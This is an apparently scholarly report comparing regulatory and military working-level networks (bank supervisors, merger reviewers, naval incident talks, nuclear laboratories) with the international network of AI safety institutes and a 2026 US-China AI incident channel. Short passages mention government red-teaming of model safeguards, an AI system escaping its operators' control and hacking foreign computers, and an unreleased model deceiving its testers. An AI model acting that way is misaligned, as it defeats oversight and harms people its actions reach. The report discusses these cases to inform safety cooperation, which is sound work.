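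Landsbanki collapsed on 7 October 2008. Iceland moved domestic deposits into a new bank and left out the foreign branches, which had more than 400,000 depositors. The next day, Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under a law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The British and Dutch governments compensated their own savers and spent years trying to recover the money from Iceland. In 2013, the court of the European Free Trade Association, to which Iceland belongs, ruled that Iceland had not broken the law on deposit insurance.

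Contact with the Icelandic authorities had given the other central bankers good information, which they used when they refused to lend freely or attached conditions, but it had little effect on what the Icelandic authorities did. To keep their May promises, the authorities would have had to force powerful domestic banks to sell assets in a falling market, and announcing publicly that the banks had to shrink might have started the run everyone feared. By October the choice was simpler and worse, since a country of about 320,000 people could hardly have paid in full.

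Central banks cooperated much better on the shortage of dollars that autumn. The Federal Reserve lent dollars to fourteen foreign central banks, which lent them on to their own commercial banks. These loans helped the borrowers and protected American markets from forced sales. In September the Federal Reserve opened credit lines for Denmark, Norway and Sweden but refused one to Iceland. The Icelanders had dealt with the same circle of central bankers, but the Americans stood to gain much less from helping them and faced a greater risk of not being repaid.

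### GE, Honeywell and the review of mergers

In October 2000, General Electric, an American maker of aircraft engines, agreed to buy Honeywell, an American maker of avionics and other aircraft systems, for over $40 billion. The US Department of Justice approved the deal in May 2001 on condition that the companies sold Honeywell's military helicopter engine business and let a new competitor service some small engines. The European Commission, which can block mergers between foreign companies if they sell enough in Europe, prohibited the deal on 3 July.

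The two authorities disagreed most about bundling. Suppose an aircraft maker pays 80 for an engine and 20 for avionics bought separately, and the merged company offers both for 95. American officials tended to see a saving of 5 for the customer. The Commission feared that competitors making only one of the products could not match the offer and would invest less or leave the market, after which the merged company could charge 105. The authorities could agree on every current price and still reach opposite conclusions, because they were predicting what competitors would do years later.

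The American and European regulators had cooperated on competition cases under a formal agreement since 1991, and their staff had been in close contact during this one. Mario Monti, the European commissioner for competition, said after the decision that such disagreements were regrettable but that nobody could rule them out. Some of the competitors that complained about the merger were American too, so the case is weak evidence of economic nationalism. It is stronger evidence that experts who talk constantly can still apply different standards. In 2005, a European court upheld the ban because of markets where the two companies competed directly, but found that the Commission had not proved its argument about bundling.

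American officials had already been looking for a forum in which to reduce such conflicts. In October 2001, authorities from fourteen jurisdictions launched the International Competition Network (ICN), which has no treaty and makes no binding rules. Slaughter counts members from more than 65 states by its second conference, in June 2003. She writes that Washington preferred a network because the United States disagreed with many trading partners about competition policy and had much to lose in negotiations over a treaty, which other countries wanted to hold in the World Trade Organization. An informal network allowed the United States to cooperate without negotiating over American law.

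How closely competition authorities can cooperate on a merger depends partly on the companies involved. The companies must give each authority business plans, price data and internal emails, which it cannot legally share without their consent. Without that consent, the American and European teams can still compare timetables and discuss the market in general terms. If a company signs a waiver, the teams can exchange its documents, question its managers together and design remedies that don't contradict each other. The waiver covers only the authorities and case it names, and each authority must still protect the information under its own law. American and European officials encouraged waivers in a joint set of best practices in 2002, and the International Competition Network published a model form in 2005.

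Companies sign because they need approval from every authority, and a merger can't go ahead until the slowest has finished. They also risk having to sell one factory to satisfy US regulators and another to satisfy EU regulators. A company may refuse if it thinks a document that looks harmless under one country's law will cause trouble under another's.

In 2012, the aerospace company United Technologies bought a competitor, Goodrich, in a deal worth about $18 billion. The American, European and Canadian authorities cooperated in reviewing it, with the help of waivers. The American and European authorities approved it on the same day and required the sale of much the same businesses. This outcome is more encouraging than that of GE and Honeywell, but the Goodrich deal raised more conventional problems, on which the two sides might also have agreed in 2001.

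European merger law has also moved closer to American law. The Commission appointed a chief competition economist in 2003, and since 2004 it has been able to block mergers that harm competition without creating a dominant company. Its 2008 guidelines accept that bundles can lower prices. Persuasion through contact with American officials could explain these changes, but so could the Commission's losses in court. In 2002, European judges overturned three of its merger bans within five months, largely because its economic analysis was poor, so it had to improve that analysis whatever its American colleagues thought.

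Regulators still reach different decisions on the same merger. In February 2012, the European Commission blocked a merger of the stock exchange operators NYSE Euronext and Deutsche Börse that the US Department of Justice had approved with conditions. In 2023, Britain's competition authority first blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, the EU accepted it with conditions, and the US Federal Trade Commission went to court to stop it. Slaughter found that competition law worldwide was not converging on a single model. Mexico had moved towards American law, for example, while several South American countries combined American and European elements.

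Competition authorities' procedures have probably converged more than their decisions. It is hard to be more precise, because a few famous disputes are poor evidence about the thousands of mergers to which no authority objected. A proper comparison would take contested mergers that two authorities both reviewed, and check whether the authorities agreed more often when the companies had signed waivers letting them share confidential information. Even that could mislead, because companies have the least reason to refuse a waiver when they expect both authorities to approve the merger.

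### Verdier's critique and the defence

Pierre-Hugues Verdier based his 2009 article *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* on the histories of banking, securities and competition regulation. He accepts that networks solve coordination problems, in which all members gain from doing the same thing and none gains from cheating. His examples include faster review of international mergers and cooperation between developed markets against securities fraud through memoranda of understanding. He objects to the claim, which he attributes to Slaughter, that such networks amount to an effective system of global governance.

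The argument is that laws, courts, legislatures and organised interests constrain national regulators, so they can't pursue the best policy for the world if it hurts people they answer to. This causes trouble when members of a regulatory network must choose between standards that benefit different countries. Diplomats could, for example, trade a tariff cut for a stricter banking rule, but bank supervisors can trade only banking rules. Either the members then weaken the standard until nobody objects, or the powerful ones impose the version they prefer.

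Regulators can also run into trouble after they agree on a standard. Each is under pressure to interpret it generously for its own companies, and the network has little ability to detect or punish this. If a few regulators do it, the others face complaints from their own industries and follow, and the standard gradually breaks down. Verdier's main example is the 1988 Basel accord, which raised capital levels in the early 1990s before banks won looser treatment from their supervisors. Cooperation also breaks down in the repeated game when detection is unreliable and punishment is mild.

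In his later article, Verdier added the financial industry and the governments of great powers to the explanation. He found that initiatives usually succeeded when regulators, industry or a great power strongly supported them and the other two tolerated them. Supervisors were fairly good at helping each other with inspections and removing obstacles to international business. They did badly at raising standards where domestic opposition was strong, at keeping capital requirements high, and at dealing with failed banks, where each state tended to seize whatever assets it could for local creditors.

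Later evidence supports Verdier's 2009 claim about domestic pressure. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) obtained leaked records of votes in the Basel Committee. A regulator was more likely to oppose a proposed rule if its country's leading bank opposed it, particularly when the rule would hit that bank unusually hard. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even where they had a larger combined share of the domestic market. Haselmann and colleagues infer that these regulators were not pursuing the national interest. If so, the "domestic master" is narrower than a country's voters or its economy, and may be a single company.

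Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), part of an online debate among international lawyers, defends the networks. It questions whether there is a better alternative, since treaty organisations that can trade concessions across many subjects often can't agree on anything, and states ignore treaties too. It therefore considers Verdier's standard too strict if it amounts to perfect compliance. It also argues that managing shared gains is worthwhile, just as contracts are worthwhile when both sides expect to benefit, and that specialists may spot opportunities diplomats would miss. But the response concedes that networks "do not work when we would most like them to work". The Basel Committee had hardly reacted to the financial crisis, and G20 leaders had taken charge.

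The two sides agree about what happened in most of these cases. Both can explain the revised Concordat, the dollar loans of 2008 and merger waivers, because everyone involved expected to gain. The 1988 accord is harder to explain this way. Countries agreed to it although it imposed costs on some of their banks, and by September 1993 the G10's large international banks met the minimum. The accord therefore achieved more than coordination for some years, but this depended on American and British market power, as Verdier would expect.

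If networks are for problems with shared gains, officials need to know which problems those are. The Icelandic case weakens this defence because it shows that the answer can change. In 2007, British and Icelandic officials could discuss the supervision of Icesave as a technical matter among colleagues. A year later, they were dealing with the question of which country's taxpayers would lose billions. A network that works only until a problem becomes expensive is still worth having, but its members shouldn't base their crisis plans on it.

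### What the AI institutes share with these regulators

The AI institutes resemble the early Basel Committee in some useful ways. Their members are mostly technical staff who face the same measurement problem, and the supervisors' agreement on risk weights suggests that such people can persuade even the strongest country to change its method. The institutes also have an advantage over bank supervisors, because several of them can test the same AI model and check each other's findings. Each bank supervisor mostly examined its own country's banks and had to take its colleagues' word about theirs.

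Power is concentrated in both banking and AI, too. In 1987, two countries controlled the financial markets that every large bank needed. Today most of the leading AI developers in the Network's member countries are in the United States, so an American government that wanted a particular testing standard could press for it by controlling access to their models. This concentration also worsens the problem of the national champion, because a finding that delays the release of an American model costs an American company money, while a warning that comes too late may mostly harm people in other countries.

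The regulators' legal powers explain much of what their networks achieved. In 2007, American bank regulators issued binding capital rules that they explicitly based on the Basel agreement (Feldman 2018). Most AI institutes can't make a testing standard binding in this way. This also spares them some conflict for now, because a voluntary standard creates few losers. If governments make the tests compulsory, companies will care much more about their scores, and the disagreements will look more like those over bank capital.

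The other difference is time. The Basel Committee took thirteen years from its first meeting to agree on a common capital rule, and another twenty-four to start systematically reviewing its members' compliance. The institutes have worked as a network for two years, and the technology they test changes faster than banking did.

Merger waivers are probably the easiest practice for the institutes to copy. A developer could sign a standard form that lets, say, the British and Japanese institutes discuss confidential findings about one unreleased model, with limits on who may see the findings and how they may use them. Company confidentiality would then no longer prevent the institutes from talking, though a government could still object. But merging companies sign waivers because they need the authorities' approval to proceed, while in most countries an AI developer can release a model without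 asking an institute. Governments could give developers a reason to sign by agreeing to accept each other's tests, so that developers wouldn't have to repeat them.

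## Case histories of working-level contact between rival states

The bank and competition regulators mostly dealt with officials of friendly governments. Contact between adversaries is a harder test of whether technical contact helps, because each side expects the other to hide things and may be preparing to fight it. If it helps even there, it ought to help AI institutes, whose governments are mostly allies, and it might help with China, which is outside their Network. The American and Soviet navies, the American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and the American and Chinese militaries have tried such contact for long enough to leave a record.

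### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly trailed each other, and some captains treated this as a contest. They cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at the other ship, while pilots flew low over the other side's ships. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after a low pass near the American carrier Essex. Nobody had fired at it, but Soviet commanders could easily have thought the Americans had shot it down.

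The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval officers did much of the negotiating. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, during a summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. Its rules are short and concrete. Ships must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and a ship watching another must not get in its way. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. The Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused, so captains have to judge what is too close.

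If a captain thinks the other side has broken a rule, the navy can complain through the naval attaché at the embassy, which keeps the dispute away from politicians and the press. Once a year, delegations of officers meet to review the incidents using ships' logs, photographs and film. During the Cold War, the two navies took turns hosting these meetings and said little about them in public.

By the usual figures, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the early 1980s. In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. That year, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a success in his article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*.

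However, the figures come from American naval officials, who never published a full list or a consistent definition of an incident. They also don't show how often the ships met. Suppose 1,000 close encounters led to 100 incidents in one year, and there were 40 incidents in a later year. If the later year had 1,600 encounters, the rate fell from 10% to 2.5%, and encounters became much safer than the totals suggest. If it had only 400, the rate stayed at 10%, and the ships just met less often. Fewer meetings are the less likely explanation, because the Soviet navy spent more time far from home in the early 1980s than in the late 1960s. But détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s, may also have made captains more careful, and comparing totals can't separate its effect from that of the agreement.

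The record during crises is better evidence because captains had more reason to take risks. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, more than 90 Soviet naval vessels were in the Mediterranean, near about 60 American ones. Soviet ships shadowed the American carriers and rehearsed attacks on them. Lynn-Jones nevertheless judged that both navies mostly kept to the rules. The annual reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut many other contacts. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and American and Soviet ships came dangerously close while searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested through naval channels, and the next review took place as usual.

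In March 1985, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. The American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, objected to the customary hospitality for a visiting Soviet delegation, and the navies had to postpone that year's review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement. *Cold War at Sea* (2000), by the naval historian David Winkler, is the fullest history of the agreement. It shows how much these meetings owed to officers who wanted to protect them from such quarrels, although a minister could still stop one.

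The agreement worked partly because it required so little. The navies did not need to trust each other's motives, and neither gave up its right to follow the other's ships. A collision could kill sailors on either side without bringing any military advantage, so in repeated-game terms the temptation to cheat was small. A breach was also hard to hide, because the other ship's crew could see it and probably photograph it.

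The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement was less useful where the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. The agreement applies only on the high seas, so the two navies could not settle the dispute through the channel it set up. The two governments settled it in 1989 with a separate joint statement on the law of passage. The agreement also did little about submerged submarines, such as the Soviet one that hit the American carrier Kitty Hawk in 1984.

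The Incidents at Sea Agreement outlived the Soviet Union, but it couldn't keep relations between the American and Russian militaries good. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended most military contacts with it. In April 2016, Russian jets flew within about ten metres of the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic, which American officials described as a simulated attack. The agreement had banned simulated attacks since 1972, and the Russian pilots or their commanders presumably knew that.

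### Cooperation between nuclear weapons laboratories

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together on measurement. Their governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it because it doubted it could check Soviet tests accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans put a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The scientists had to agree on details such as where to drill and which data to hand over. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, after negotiating new rules for checking it.

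The Soviet Union broke up a year later, leaving more than a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for nuclear weapons. Its security system had relied on guards, closed cities and the fear of punishment. The system was designed to keep foreign spies out, not to stop employees from stealing, and many sites had never measured exactly how much material they held. In 1992, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough to pass as normal production losses. Police caught him only by chance.

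In February 1992, the directors of the two main Russian weapons laboratories visited their American counterparts at Los Alamos and Livermore, who travelled to Russia later that month. *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume history of the collaboration that followed, was edited by Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and includes contributions from American and Russian participants. The scientists began with basic research, such as experiments with very strong magnetic fields, before they worked on securing nuclear material.

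The US and Russian governments already had an assistance programme, but they argued over who would pay taxes and accept liability for accidents, and how much access American inspectors would have to check that the money was well spent. Russian officials at first offered access only to a fuel plant whose uranium was not enriched enough for weapons. In 1994, the US Department of Energy let its laboratories make contracts directly with Russian institutes, starting with about $2 million. By the end of that year, the laboratories and institutes had improved security at a building of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow that held weapons-grade uranium.

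A typical upgrade combined better fences and locks with detectors that sounded an alarm when someone carried nuclear material through a door. Staff put tamper-evident seals on containers, measured their contents, and entered the results in a computer. An employee could then no longer hide a theft among estimated losses. Over the next fifteen years, the wider American programme paid for improvements at most Russian sites that held such material.

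The scientists could agree where diplomats had stalled because they could work on the security problem without revealing most of what their governments wanted to hide. An American could help a Russian colleague build a radiation detector without learning how Russian warheads worked. The scientists also treated each other as equals. The Russians knew that their American colleagues had worked on nuclear weapons too, and they could explain what help they wanted without being lectured about Russia's failings. After some early successes, each side had evidence that the other kept its promises.

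But it isn't clear how much of this was trust. In the 1990s, the Russian laboratories often could not pay their staff, so American contracts were valuable whatever the Russians thought of the Americans. Hecker and the other contributors are also describing their own life's work, so they have little reason to dwell on projects that failed. Money alone is not a good explanation, because the governments' own programme also had money and moved more slowly. The laboratories seem to have moved faster because their staff knew each other and could start with small contracts that did not require a treaty.

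The cooperation was shrinking before the Crimea crisis. Both countries' security services restricted visits from the late 1990s, and Russia, by then richer, disliked being treated as an aid recipient. It let the main agreement on American assistance expire in 2013 and replaced it with a narrower one. But that September the two governments signed an agreement on joint nuclear research that could have put the laboratories on a more equal footing.

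The US-Russian nuclear research agreement had little chance to work. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the US Department of Energy stopped most contacts with Russian nuclear scientists. That December, Russian officials told the Americans they would end most joint work on securing nuclear material in Russia, and in 2016 Russia suspended the research agreement. Many of the scientists still respected each other, but they couldn't visit each other's sites or sign contracts without permission. The improved locks and detectors stayed in Russia, where Russian institutes now had to pay for their upkeep.

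### The US-China maritime talks

In January 1998, the American defence secretary, William Cohen, and the Chinese defence minister, Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. A dangerous encounter in 1994 between the American carrier Kitty Hawk and a Chinese submarine, and a crisis over Taiwan in 1996, had shown that their forces needed a way to discuss safety. Like the American-Soviet agreement, it provides for yearly meetings of officers, but it commits the two militaries only to consult each other and contains no rules of behaviour.

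In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. Diplomats negotiated their release. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting under the maritime agreement until September, when they still disagreed about what to discuss.

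The Americans wanted to talk about how pilots and captains should behave when they encountered each other, but the Chinese wanted American planes and ships to stop spying on their coast. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing and other resources. The United States treats most of that area as open to its military. A rule about safe distances would not have settled this disagreement, and Chinese officials feared it would make American surveillance look legitimate.

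The United States and China also faced different risks. American and Soviet warships had followed each other across the world's oceans, so officers on both sides could imagine being in danger. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces, however, happened near China. The risk of an accident also gave China a way to discourage American flights there, and safer encounters would have removed some of that pressure. Some Chinese analysts compared such safety rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed.

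The United States and China agreed on rules for safe encounters between ships in 2014 and added rules for aircraft in 2015. The rules were voluntary, and the underlying dispute continued. In October 2023, the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. That count depends on what American officers consider risky, but it suggests that 25 years of talks had not made pilots more careful.

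Beijing had cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It also called off talks between senior commanders and suspended cooperation on climate and drugs. The Pentagon's count of risky intercepts starts in the autumn of 2021, so the cancellation can't explain all of the increase. But it does show that Chinese leaders treated the talks as a favour they could withdraw to punish the United States, even though a safety channel is most useful when relations are bad.

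The maritime talks resumed in Hawaii in April 2024, after a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The latest round took place in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, while Xi was hosting Donald Trump elsewhere in China. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the American command described "discussions between operators" about unsafe encounters. The Chinese navy said the meetings aimed to "implement the important consensus reached by the two heads of ...". The Americans thus presented the talks as a professional matter, while the Chinese presented them as a result of good relations between the leaders. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress was slow, partly because American administration officials disagreed about it.

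### China and the AI institutes' Network

China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. It wasn't a founding member of the Network a year later and had no AI safety institute at the time. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest described the association as a coalition of existing bodies and wrote that its main job at first was to represent China in international discussions. Several members test models, but the association had few staff of its own.

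In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written just before the Network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) considered whether China should join. They thought that excluding a country so close to the frontier of AI development could lead to conflicting safety standards. It would also leave a gap in protection, because an attacker can use a dangerous model from any country. This argument is stronger when anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that once developers publish the weights, the risks spread across borders irreversibly, and call managing these risks a shared international interest.

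The American and British institutes can easily fill part of this gap without China's consent, because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Either institute can download a Chinese model and test it, but only after its release, when it is too late to ask for a delay. Chinese testers have less access to the leading American companies' models, because those companies keep their weights secret.

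The main argument against Chinese membership is that existing members would probably say less at meetings Chinese officials attended, even about subjects they had discussed freely before. Adan and colleagues note that an institute may not want to share a model's design or the techniques that bring out its full abilities, in case another country uses them to build stronger systems. Some test results also reveal how well a model could help with a cyberattack. A tester might discuss these matters with an ally's intelligence agency, but would be very unlikely to discuss them with China's.

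Adan and colleagues therefore suggest tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would make the decisions and have full access to shared resources, while Chinese universities, research groups or individual experts could join particular projects as associates or observers. Members could, for example, discuss with them what counts as an AI incident, which reveals almost nothing about any company's model. This seems better than a choice between full membership and none, and it resembles how the weapons laboratories started with magnetic fields and avoided warhead design.

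Adan and colleagues also noted in 2024 that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who could join. In practice, China could join only if the United States agreed, and US officials call China their main competitor in AI. China may not want to be a junior member of a group that the United States and Britain started. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

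### The AI incident channel of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed immediately. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Economic officials made the next serious attempt. On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese negotiators in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks did not cover American export controls on chips. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of consultations on trade.

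Trump and Xi approved the idea when they met in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ in only a few words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese version has "AI" in both places. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two countries had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government kept its own. The difference is probably harmless, as long as both sides mean the same systems.

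More importantly, neither text defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify a starting date or what information the two sides would exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November, public statements still did not make clear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

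In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, they will be discussing the same subject as the Network, but without its other members.

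Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that AI should not be allowed to take major military actions on its own (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). This would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement Bessent described, so the two governments could later disagree about what was agreed.

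According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, officials were preparing it within the two countries' trade consultations, and Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the September round. Neither government appears to have published an account of the November round by early December, so it may have been held quietly or postponed. There was also no public sign that the incident channel had begun operating.

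The channel is vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, under a rule that Bessent's department had helped to write. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip curbs among the strains on the two countries' truce. The same few people are responsible for AI safety, tariffs and chips, and if they quarrel about one they may stop talking about the others. But Bessent and He can reach their leaders quickly, which few technical officials can do.

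Even a well-staffed channel would carry only the alerts that each government wants to send. Suppose an American AI system causes damage in China by accident. Let p be the probability that China would otherwise notice the damage and blame the American government, G what the United States would lose from that mistake, and C the cost of an alert in embarrassment and lost secrets. The United States gains by sending the alert if

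p × G > C.

With G = 10 and C = 4, it should warn China if p is 0.6, because pG is 6, which is more than C. If p is 0.1, it should keep quiet. The channel would therefore be most useful for incidents that the other side is likely to discover anyway, such as an AI system that escapes its operators' control and breaks into foreign computers. A laboratory that finds its unreleased model deceiving its testers has much less reason to want a rival government to know.

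American and Soviet captains both knew about every near-collision because both ships were present. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement listed forbidden acts, used naval attachés who were already in place, and had officers review the year's incidents. The AI channel between the United States and China, as announced, has none of these features, and its lack of rules makes it more like the two countries' 1998 maritime agreement. American and Chinese testers could start to fix this by writing a short list of incidents that both governments would want to hear about.

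Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, suggests that the talks cover a more ambitious subject, what developers must do before they release a system. That would require each government to impose duties on its own companies. When Trump approved the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two governments can begin talks on incidents without settling this disagreement, but it will limit what they can do about the incidents' causes.

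### Scientists' meetings

American and Chinese AI researchers also meet without their governments having to agree on anything. In May 2026, Singapore hosted its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues count more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The Chinese contributors came from universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took part, as did staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes and the EU's AI Office. No contributor is listed as affiliated with the American centre.

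The contributors agreed on research priorities, including tests that still work when a model can recognize them. They also want shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI, which is close to what the official channel is supposed to provide. But Bengio and colleagues call the result a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". No contributor can order a government to send an alert, and a Chinese professor who learns of an accident at a state laboratory may commit a crime by telling a foreign colleague.

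Their agreement is also weak evidence of trust, because the research gives away so little advantage that even states that distrust each other might share it. The meeting was more useful for finding out who works on what and what terms they use. If officials later have to define an AI incident, they can ask researchers in both countries who have already discussed the problem together.

The distinction between scientists and officials is blurred. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority supplied much of the meeting's secretariat, and China's industry ministry is indirectly represented among the contributors through its research academy. Because Singapore belongs to the Network, it can bring Chinese researchers together with staff of other members without anyone having to decide whether China should join. Scientists at the weapons laboratories had stronger official ties, since they worked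 for the state and had its permission to sign contracts and enter guarded buildings. AI researchers who meet in Singapore can compare methods, but they would need similar permission to jointly test a model that either country considers sensitive.

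## The documentary record of the AI institutes' network

Governments have let their AI institutes test models together since 2024 and have published a good deal about this work. Almost all of it consists of press releases, joint statements and test summaries in which the participants describe themselves. These are good sources for dates, membership and test results, but poor ones for how institutes responded to awkward requests from each other, because participants are unlikely to publicize a refusal.

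### The British-American memorandum

The British and American governments agreed their memorandum on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing the two institutes. According to the official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to do technical research together, "explore" exchanging staff, and share information about all their activities.

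The institutes would share information only as national laws, regulations and contracts allow. Contracts matter most because an institute gets unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and a developer can use that agreement to limit what one institute tells the other.

The joint test was the easiest of these intentions for an outsider to check, and the two institutes carried it out. In November 2024, they and the Singaporean institute led a test of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. This is some evidence that the two institutes do what they say they will, but the test was an easy request because neither had to show the other anything secret. Their published accounts of that year's work don't mention an exchange of staff.

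### Tests before release

The two institutes went beyond the memorandum by testing two models before their public release. Anthropic gave them access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI gave them access to o1, released on 5 December. Each time, the institutes had the model for a limited period, gave the developer their findings before the release, and published a joint summary some weeks later. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and also examined how easily users could get round Claude's safeguards.

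NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the American and British institutes' "joint" evaluation as "separate but complementary tests". To test hacking, the American institute used 40 publicly available challenges. The British institute used 47, including 32 private ones, but reported results only for the challenges it rated "apprentice" level. Each institute compared the new model with older ones, and the table gives the best older model's score in brackets.

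| Model tested | American institute: all 40 challenges | British institute: apprentice-level challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% (35%) | 36% (29%) |
| o1 | 45% (35%) | 36% (46%) |

On the American institute's challenges, Claude did slightly worse than the best older model and o1 did better, but the results were reversed on the British institute's challenges. The two institutes used different challenges, and some of the disagreement may also be chance. Scores of 32.5% and 35% on 40 challenges differ by only one challenge solved, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

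The testers' methods probably mattered as well, because the two summaries also give different scores for the older models. In December the institutes compared o1 with the same four models they had reported on in November. The best score among these four rose from 36% to 46% on the British apprentice challenges, and fell from 57% to 49% on an American test of how well a model can improve other AI models. Neither summary explains the changes. One likely reason is that the testers had altered the software through which the models use tools, since NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* notes that both institutes adapted theirs to cope with o1's difficulties. If an institute's own figure for the same models can change by 10 points in a month, a 10-point gap between two institutes is weak evidence that they disagree about the model.

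Working side by side gave the institutes a chance to notice such problems, but they could do this without sharing their most sensitive material. The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model, and it is unclear from the summaries whether the American institute saw them in confidence. The American institute tested o1 with help from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies, and it may not have been free to share their methods.

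The stronger evidence of cooperation is that both institutes had access to each model before its release. The change in Washington did not immediately end the cooperation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how staff of both institutes had probed their safeguards for weaknesses. In September 2026, the White House reportedly sought a delay in British access that would have ruled out parallel testing before release.

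### The San Francisco launch

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the American institute became the Network's first chair. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET*, the meeting covered testing, risk assessment, and synthetic content (images, sound and text that AI produces). Developers, academics and scientists from governments outside the Network also attended.

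The announcement that drew the most attention was "more than $11 million" for research on the risks of synthetic content. The individual pledges add up to that figure only if Australia's and South Korea's funding is counted for a single year.

| Funder | Pledge, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | 3.80 |
| Knight Foundation | 3.00 |
| South Korea | 1.80 a year, for four years |
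| Australia | 1.42 a year |
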